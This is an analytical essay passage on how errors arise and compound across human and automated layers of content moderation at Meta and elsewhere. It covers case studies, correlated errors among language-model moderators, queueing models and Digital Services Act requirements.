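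Arabic dialects differ considerably, and BSR suspected that posts in Palestinian Arabic had gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. It also thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because their training data contained errors made by reviewers who lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge.

If both suspicions are right, each layer could have repeated the other's errors. Reviewers who did not know Palestinian Arabic would have upheld some of the classifier's wrong flags, and their decisions would have become new training labels. Hebrew was less exposed to this problem because it is more standardised and its reviewers were likely to understand the context.

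BSR suggested that Meta investigate poor routing and higher classifier error rates as possible causes, but did not measure their effects. It also could not determine the right number of removals in each language, because Meta had no figures on how much violating content there was in Israel and Palestine. Part of the difference might therefore reflect how often people broke the rules. BSR found no sign that Meta had intentionally favoured either side, but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

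BSR traced another error to an employee in Meta's outsourced services, who added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a blocklist while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's software then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were widely using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered days earlier.

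As with the Colombian cartoon, software applied one person's bad entry to everyone. But Meta began looking for the cause as soon as it received a report about the hashtag on 11 May, and published an explanation the next day. The faulty entry may have been easier to find because the report concerned the whole hashtag, whereas the 215 appeals in the Colombian case each concerned an individual post. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve blocklist additions made by outside contractors.

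Wrongful removals also affected other posts by the same authors that no layer had judged to break a rule. When Meta removed a post, it could add a strike to the author's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts lower in people's feeds. Meta cancelled the strike if the author won an appeal, but a strike from a wrongful removal stayed if the author never appealed.

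Meta has since changed several of these layers. Meta (2022) reported that it had launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) announced that a new system had been detecting Arabic dialects since November 2024 and sending posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. Meta expects the system to reduce errors, but the update includes no comparison of error rates before and after.

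Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented and has stopped work on four. One of those four was to explain more precisely why a post had received a strike. Meta already does this in most cases but has stopped planning to do it in the rest. BSR recommended these explanations partly so that users could make better-informed appeals.

The improvements may also be easier to check in Arabic than in Hebrew. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2024) says *The Guardian* reported in August 2024 that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without one, Meta would have trouble telling whether a new Hebrew classifier reduced misses. That October, shortly before dialect routing began, civil-society groups called the company's follow-up insufficient in a letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

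### A Holocaust-denial post that survived six reports

Most of the errors above are wrongful removals, but Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes a failure to remove an Instagram post with false and distorted claims about the Holocaust. Users reported the post six times after it appeared in September 2020. Meta's systems handled four of the reports, either finding no violation or closing the report automatically. Human reviewers handled the other two and wrongly left the post up. When a user appealed, Meta's software closed the appeal under a policy from early in the pandemic that was meant to save reviewers' time for riskier posts. The Oversight Board then took up the case.

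The two reviewers may have shared a blind spot with the software, or they may have made unrelated mistakes. The case shows more clearly that six reports do not guarantee six reviews. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of recognising the violation, six reviewers would all miss it about 1.6% of the time, while two would both miss it 25% of the time. By closing reports and the appeal without review, the software gave people fewer chances to correct the mistake.

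### Why corrected errors rarely become public cases

In all these cases except LinkedIn's, ordinary review failed to correct the error at its source, and someone outside had to intervene, as with the "napalm girl" photograph. This does not mean that ordinary review usually fails, because its successes seldom give anyone a reason to publicise them.

The Colombian cartoon illustrates this unusually well because the Board published the number of appeals as well as the details of one. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won and had no reason to take their cases further, so the case that reached the Board came from one of the five who lost. That user's experience alone would wrongly suggest that Meta's appeal reviewers could not recognise political satire.

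Selection bias is just as strong when reviewers check a classifier's flags. If a reviewer clears a post that the classifier wrongly flagged, the post stays up and its author may never learn of the flag. Authors can complain about a removal only if the reviewer upheld the flag. A collection of their complaints would therefore include none of the cases in which a reviewer corrected the classifier, however common those cases were.

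As a hypothetical example, suppose an outside body has time to examine ten wrongful removals from each of two platforms. On both, reviewers check every flag before the platform removes anything.

| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags that reviewers reject | 95,000 | 50,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 5,000 | 50,000 |
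| Removals that the outside body examines | 10 | 10 |
| Examined cases in which a reviewer confirmed the flag | 10 | 10 |

The careless reviewers remove ten times as many permitted posts, but the published cases look the same.

When the Oversight Board chooses a case, it prompts Meta to look at the post again, and Meta then reversed its decisions on both the cartoon and the wampum belt. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a category for such reversals, the "summary" decision. They show that people at Meta can recognise the errors when they look again. But those people know that the Board has picked out the post, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of an ordinary appeal.

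Which cases reach the press depends on who is willing and able to talk. The two fathers had police findings in their favour and agreed to discuss an accusation that many innocent people would rather keep private. EFF pointed out that others might be at greater risk, such as LGBT parents in places where the police are hostile to them. Publicity can also change the outcome. Hill reported that Google restored a Colorado mother's account after four months, once the newspaper had asked about it.

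Missed violations are less likely than wrongful removals to become public cases. A user whose violating post stays up has no reason to complain, so someone else has to notice the post, report it and persist when the platform does nothing. Wrongful removals are therefore prominent among the public cases, but this is not evidence that they are more common than missed violations.

The cases show that certain failures are possible. A bank entry can remain in place after 210 correct appeal decisions, and two reviewers can remove a post that a classifier could not classify with confidence. To measure how often such failures happen, a platform would have to sample decisions at random and record what each layer did. The Oversight Board recommended part of this after an earlier case about images of breast cancer symptoms, asking Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of automated removals.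 Meta indicated that it had implemented the recommendation or was already doing the work, but the Board rated its response "not comprehensive".

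## What the evidence implies for the design of layered moderation

Facebook had human reviewers check both the "napalm girl" photograph and the Colombian police cartoon, but they could not change the rule that led to the photograph's removal or the image-bank entry that led to the cartoon's. A platform needs to know how its errors arise before it pays for another layer of moderation.

### A way to question the rule

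When reviewers all make the same error because they faithfully apply the same rule, someone has to be able to challenge that rule. Besides "keep" and "remove", a platform could let reviewers refer a post to a small team that can make an exception and propose a change to the rule. If one rule leads to many referrals, the platform can learn of the problem before a newspaper reports it.

Meta lets some review teams apply exceptions to its rules. Its cross-check programme gives certain posts extra review before removal, based on who posted them or on selection by an algorithm. In its reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations on the programme, Meta agreed that teams able to apply exceptions should review posts that matter for human rights. It had not given larger groups of reviewers the same freedom because, it wrote, "quality and consistency of review suffers". The reply gives no figures,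 but the objection is reasonable, and Facebook made much the same case in 2016. A referral option meets part of the objection, since front-line reviewers only have to spot doubtful cases and a few trained people decide them.

Letting reviewers refer posts would create another queue. Facebook was receiving more than a million complaints a day in 2016, so a referral rate of 1% would have given the team more than 10,000 posts a day. Referrals would also have to stop counting as errors in quality scores, or reviewers who can lose their jobs over their error rate will not make them.

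Reviewers will not refer a post if the rule's result looks right to them, so people outside the process also need to examine some decisions. The Board urged Meta to let outside researchers study unpublished data on its systems for preventing wrongful removals, and Meta agreed to look for ways to do so. Outsiders need a random sample of decisions as well as the cases that users bring them. Because they are slow and can disagree among themselves, as the Board did over the speech from Syria, they are more useful for finding bad rules than for deciding individual posts.

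### Separate labels for training and testing

A classifier that has learned its annotators' mistakes will do well on a test marked by the same annotators. To expose those mistakes, a platform can have a separate group label the test posts. If the platform suspects that the original annotators misjudged posts in a dialect, the separate group should include people who speak it. The expense is modest, because a test needs far fewer labels than training does.

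The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Salako and Strigini's theorem supports it in principle, and an experiment with language models shows how a shared mistake can inflate a test score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to mark other models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

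The experiment is also a warning to platforms that audit with language models, as Meta has begun to do when measuring violations. Such an audit needs human judgements of at least a sample of posts as a reference.

The main objection is that two groups of annotators will disagree for reasons unrelated to the classifier. One group may be careless or read the rule differently, and experts then have to settle the disagreements. Separate labels also will not reveal a fault in a rule that both groups follow.

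### The reviewer's judgement before the machine's

To limit automation bias, a platform can hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. She then sees the score and may change her decision. In the City University mammography experiment, readers using the program caught far fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers working without it. This suggests that recording a first answer could help considerably, although the experiment did not test it. The readers had instructions not to reverse a decision to recall a patient because the program had marked nothing, but without a recorded first answer, nobody could tell whether they followed them.

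A recorded first answer lets the platform measure what the machine's advice does. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, start from a procedure in which a person lists the answers she thinks possible and an AI then revises the list. They set limits on two failures:

P(AI's list omits the right answer | person's list included it) ≤ ε

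P(AI's list omits the right answer | person's list omitted it) ≤ δ

The first limit protects a person's correct judgements, and the second makes the AI useful where the person was wrong. Noorani and colleagues tested a version with several rounds of conversation on simulated medical diagnoses and on picture puzzles solved by crowd workers. Tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy predictably.

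The method suits tasks with many possible answers. For a keep-or-remove decision, an AI could satisfy both limits by always listing both options, which would not help the reviewer. Moderation teams can still count the two failures separately, as mistakes left uncorrected and correct judgements abandoned. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 posts and get 900 right before they see the score. After seeing it, they correct 60 of their 100 mistakes but abandon 72 (8%) of their correct judgements. Their total errors rise from 100 to 112, even though they fixed most of their original mistakes.

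Recording two answers takes time. The Snapchat moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, so an extra three seconds would add a sixth to the workload, and Alberdi and colleagues warned that time pressure causes misses. A less time-consuming option is to hide the score on a random 5% of posts and compare decisions made with and without it to measure how much the score influences reviewers.

Even without a score, a reviewer may assume that a post in the hate speech queue is probably hate speech. Meta raised a similar concern in response to the Board's suggestion that it use its past overturn rates to decide how quickly and severely to act on posts awaiting review. Meta refused to let those rates guide new decisions because this could "create an assumption of a violation before the review is conducted". Mixing some unflagged posts into the queue would make that assumption less reliable.

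### Checks on what a bank copies

Two people should approve an image before it enters a matching bank, and the second should decide without seeing the first approval. Meta's rules for the bank in the Colombian case already called for two reviewers, so this safeguard is not enough by itself. It is weakest when both reviewers have the same training and work to the same targets.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to have employees from different teams approve the lists of accounts that get extra protection from wrongful removal. Meta declined to add a second person, saying that this would take staff away from urgent cases, and relied on regular audits and quality checks instead. But several teams do approve Meta's "technical corrections", which switch off enforcement in narrow situations, such as when a reputable publisher posts so often that the spam classifier flags it.

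The objection that extra checking takes too much time is weaker for a matching bank, because one entry can determine whether thousands of posts are removed. If an entry removes 1,000 copies, an extra minute spent checking it adds 0.06 seconds per removal.

Some bad entries will still get through, so every bank also needs something like the "appeals circuit breaker" that some of Meta's teams use. It should pause an entry based on the share of appeals that succeed rather than the number. Suppose reviewers mistakenly restore 3% of appealed posts that break the rules. A correct entry for a popular image might attract 1,000 appeals, of which about 30 would succeed, so a rule that pauses entries after five successful appeals would wrongly suspend it. A rule that pauses an entry if at least half of its first ten appeals succeed would suspend it only about five times in a million, if the reviewers'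 mistakes were independent. The cartoon, with 98% of appeals succeeding, would almost certainly have triggered this second rule.

A pause could let terrorist propaganda spread while staff check the entry. To reduce that risk, the platform can send new matches to reviewers during the pause instead of leaving them up. The trigger does not work where users cannot appeal, and Meta does not allow appeals for some material, including violations of its child sexual exploitation policy. For that material, the platform has to rely on careful approval and random audits.

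### Posts that no layer flagged

Better reviewers cannot catch violations that are never sent to them. A random sample of unflagged posts can show how many violations remain and what kinds they are. Meta told the Oversight Board that it periodically samples content for this purpose and uses the results to improve detection.

Reviewing a sample of unflagged posts helps estimate how many violations remain among such posts and find those the classifier has not learned to recognise. It would be a poor way to clean up a platform, because nearly all the work goes into harmless posts. In the earlier example, a sample of 10,000 unflagged posts contained about 30 violations. At 18 seconds a post, reviewers would need 50 hours to find them, before any second checks.

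*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) uses a simulation to show what can happen without such a check. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful, but the videos began arriving only after text posts had filled the review queue, and people viewed them for a shorter time. A system that chose posts for review by the immediate benefit of reviewing each one never had a video reviewed. It therefore had no labels to teach it that videos were usually harmful, and it left them all up.

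Lykouris and Weng's remedy is to reserve one place in the queue for a post that the software cannot yet classify, and to have people review that post first. This takes less labour than random sampling, but it works only for kinds of post that the software can already tell apart, whereas a random sample can also turn up kinds of violation that nobody has defined.

### Where reviewers do better than the classifier

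Platforms commonly let software act on posts it classifies with high confidence and send the uncertain ones to people. But posts that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for the reviewers. Human review helps most on posts that the classifier is likely to get wrong and the reviewer is likely to get right.

Suppose a classifier has flagged 1,000 posts and reviewers have time for 100, so the classifier decides the other 900. The platform has measured the error rates of both the classifier and the reviewers. The classifier's confidence matches its real error rates.

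| Kind of post | Number | Classifier wrong | Reviewer wrong | Errors prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded slang | 100 | 45% | 40% | 5 |
| Quoted slurs | 100 | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| Everything else | 800 | 5% | 4% | 1 |

Without review, the classifier makes 115 mistakes. If the platform sends moderators the posts that the classifier is least sure of, they see the coded slang and the total falls to 110. If it sends them the posts on which they have the biggest advantage over the classifier, they see the quoted slurs and the total falls to 90. Reviewing 100 posts chosen at random would prevent about four errors, so routing by uncertainty, which prevents five, is hardly better than chance here.

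The experiment with Korean comments showed a related weakness. Most of the mistakes were on comments that people never saw because the copies of GPT-4o agreed about them. The two meta-analyses suggest that human review can also do harm when reviewers have the final say on posts that the classifier judges better than they do.

To route posts this way, a platform has to know how accurate its reviewers are. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argues that leading methods for assigning cases need a prediction from every person on the same case, which is unrealistic at work, and don't address limits on people's capacity. A platform could settle for estimating reviewers' average error rates on each kind of post, using a few hundred examples that experts have judged. Those averages will go out of date as slang changes, and they are least reliable where the experts disagree.

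### Too few reviewers for the queue

The 100 reviews in that example all happen at the same time. In practice, posts keep arriving, and a post can do most of its harm while it waits for review. Lykouris and Weng model this problem with three decisions. Software first keeps or removes each new post, then decides whether to put it in the review queue, and finally chooses which waiting post the next free reviewer will see.

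In the model, every post belongs to a type that the software recognises, but only a person can discover how harmful the individual post is. Let c be the harm a post does in each period it stays up, with a negative value if the post is beneficial. For posts that nobody reviews, the average loss per period is:

if the software leaves that type up: the average of max(c, 0)

if the software removes that type: the average of max(−c, 0)

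The software picks the option with the smaller loss, r. If people keep viewing the post for ℓ periods, the average loss from failing to review it is r × ℓ.

This is why a borderline post is not always the best one to review. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm each and the other half do 1 unit of good each. The average is zero, so the software has no basis for choosing between keeping and removing them, but r is only 0.5. In another type, a fifth of the posts do 10 units of harm each and the rest do 5 units of good each. The software rightly leaves this type up, because the harm from keeping it averages 2 units per post, while the good lost by removing it would average 4. Yet r is 2, so reviewing one of these posts is worth four times as much as reviewing a borderline one.

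Every post that joins the queue also makes later posts wait. Lykouris and Weng's rule therefore admits a post only if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

They set β at 1/√(K × L), where K is the number of post types and L is the longest viewing time. With two types, each viewed for 5,000 periods, β is 0.01. The system would admit borderline posts while no more than 25 of them were waiting, and the others while no more than 100 were. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting queue length for how quickly they can review that type.

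Lykouris and Weng's rule performs better than sending either no posts or all posts to review. Suppose one post arrives each period and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. With no review, every post incurs its full expected loss. If the platform queues everything, the backlog grows until nearly every post reaches the reviewer after its audience has gone, so the long-run loss is almost as high. Under either policy, the excess over the lowest loss the available reviewers could achieve grows in proportion to how long people view the posts. Under the rule, the upper limit on this excess grows only with the square root of viewing time, so quadrupling the viewing time roughly doubles the limit. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed, deterministic policy can improve on the square root in every case.

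In a simulation where reviewing capacity repeatedly dropped from nine units to two, a rule that accounted for the queue stayed close to the benchmark, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse. But the data were synthetic, and the rule relied on advance information about how harm varied within each type.

Most importantly, the model's reviewers never make mistakes. With real reviewers, r overstates the value of a review, since a person who misjudges coded slang 40% of the time prevents only part of the harm. A platform would do better to replace r with the expected reduction in harm from a review. This is the reviewer's advantage over the classifier, which also decided the earlier example. Lykouris and Weng do not solve the problem of imperfect reviewers.

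### A second language model as a second layer

A platform short of reviewers may use a second language model to check the first one's decisions. The second model counts as a layer if it can flag or clear a post, but it may correct very few errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Kim and colleagues examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models in the smaller collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions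 that both got wrong.

Adding more models does not necessarily correct errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote was less accurate than the best model partly because it gave weaker models equal weight, but correlated errors also contributed. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

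These figures don't translate directly into moderation, because when the only options are "keep" and "remove", two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A platform instead needs to know how often both are wrong.

Forecasting studies give more direct evidence because they measure how strongly errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It contrasts these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. That comparison is shaky because the people answered different questions and surprising events can inflate such correlations.

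If two models each missed 10% of violations and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the second would catch about 21 of every 100 violations that the first missed. With a correlation of 0.2, it would catch about 72. Two equally accurate models could therefore differ greatly in how many of a third model's misses they catch.

To choose a second model, a platform should run each candidate on posts that the first model got wrong, using human reference judgements. It should repeat the test, because a language model may answer differently each time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and compares all the pairings. It then uses the other models to estimate how often a pair would agree on a wrong answer anyway. This helps to show whether two models share an error because they are unusually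 similar or because the question has a tempting wrong option. Either way, a shared miss adds the same amount to the platform's final error count.

A second model is more likely to help if it uses information the first did not, such as the conversation around a post, or if it checks a different kind of program, such as the keyword filters in the Reddit comparison.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

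EU law already requires platforms to measure some of this. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, they must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate and the safeguards they apply. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Small companies are generally exempt.

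Neither article examines how often reviewers repeat the software's mistakes. To show what the second layer adds, the report would need results for both layers on the same random sample, with separate counts for violating and permitted posts.

The Oversight Board asked Meta for the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations in cross-check, weighted by how many people saw or would have seen the posts. Meta agreed to work towards an annual report but would not commit to particular figures.

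Article 20 covers complaints from users whose posts a platform has removed and from people whose reports it has rejected. Its sixth paragraph requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". It does not stop a platform from removing a post automatically in the first place.

The wording fits very different kinds of review. One reviewer might read the post and the user's explanation, reach a decision, and only then learn what the software recommended. Another might see "reject appeal" and have five seconds to confirm it. Article 20 also requires diligent handling of complaints, so regulators may well object to the second process, but they cannot tell which process a platform uses just from knowing that a person was involved.

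### Testing whether human review is independent

Human review has a mixed record, as the Colombian cartoon and the fathers' medical photographs show. Sometimes the second review never happens. Meta told the Board that in one part of cross-check it avoids backlogs by letting the previous decision stand after a certain time. A post eligible for a second review can therefore miss it because the queue is too long.

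A platform can test its appeal process with old removals that an expert panel has found to be wrong. It would give the posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and show only one group a recommendation to uphold each removal. If the group that sees the recommendation restores 50% of the posts and the other restores 80%, the recommendation has lowered the share of wrongful removals reversed by 30 percentage points. Hiding the recommendation until reviewers have decided should reduce this effect.

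If both groups instead restore only 20%, deference to the recommendation cannot explain the result, so the platform should look at the rule, the training and the information available to reviewers. It could repeat the test with the users' explanations attached, or with staff who are allowed to make exceptions. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta makes it hard for users to support their appeals with evidence, which can leave reviewers without the information they need.

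The test shares a weakness with the Snapchat experiment, which also used planted errors. Reviewers who notice an unusual number of wrong recommendations will become more suspicious than normal, so the platform should scatter the test posts thinly through the ordinary queue.

### When fewer layers are better

Every layer takes time, and some make decisions worse. Suppose a second reviewer with the same training checks each of 100,000 human decisions and makes the final decision. At 18 seconds per check, this takes 500 hours. Suppose also that the first reviewers made 5,000 errors, and the second reviewers correct 30% of them, or 1,500. They also reverse 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, which creates 950 new errors. The second review therefore produces a net gain of 550 correct decisions, or one for about every 55 minutes of reviewing.

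By comparison, the 100 reviews of quoted slurs in the routing example would take 30 minutes and prevent 25 errors, or one every 72 seconds. The platform would do much better to move its second reviewers to posts like those. If no such posts remain, skipping the second review may be better than lengthening the queue.

Extra layers of human review also expose more people to harmful material. If two reviewers must approve every decision about a video of a killing, two people have to watch it. Automatic matching spares reviewers from seeing the same video each time somebody uploads a copy, which is a strong reason to keep matching banks despite their errors. The second approval is most useful when the video enters the bank, since one more viewing can then prevent mistakes on every later copy.

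Meta uses a system called Dynamic Multi Review to require more human reviews for posts that are spreading fast, have many views or could do serious harm. Its reply to the Board includes no evidence that this reduces errors, but the principle makes sense because some errors do much more harm than others. Fifty-five minutes of work is very little to prevent a false report of child abuse to the police, but far too much to correct a decision about a spam comment.
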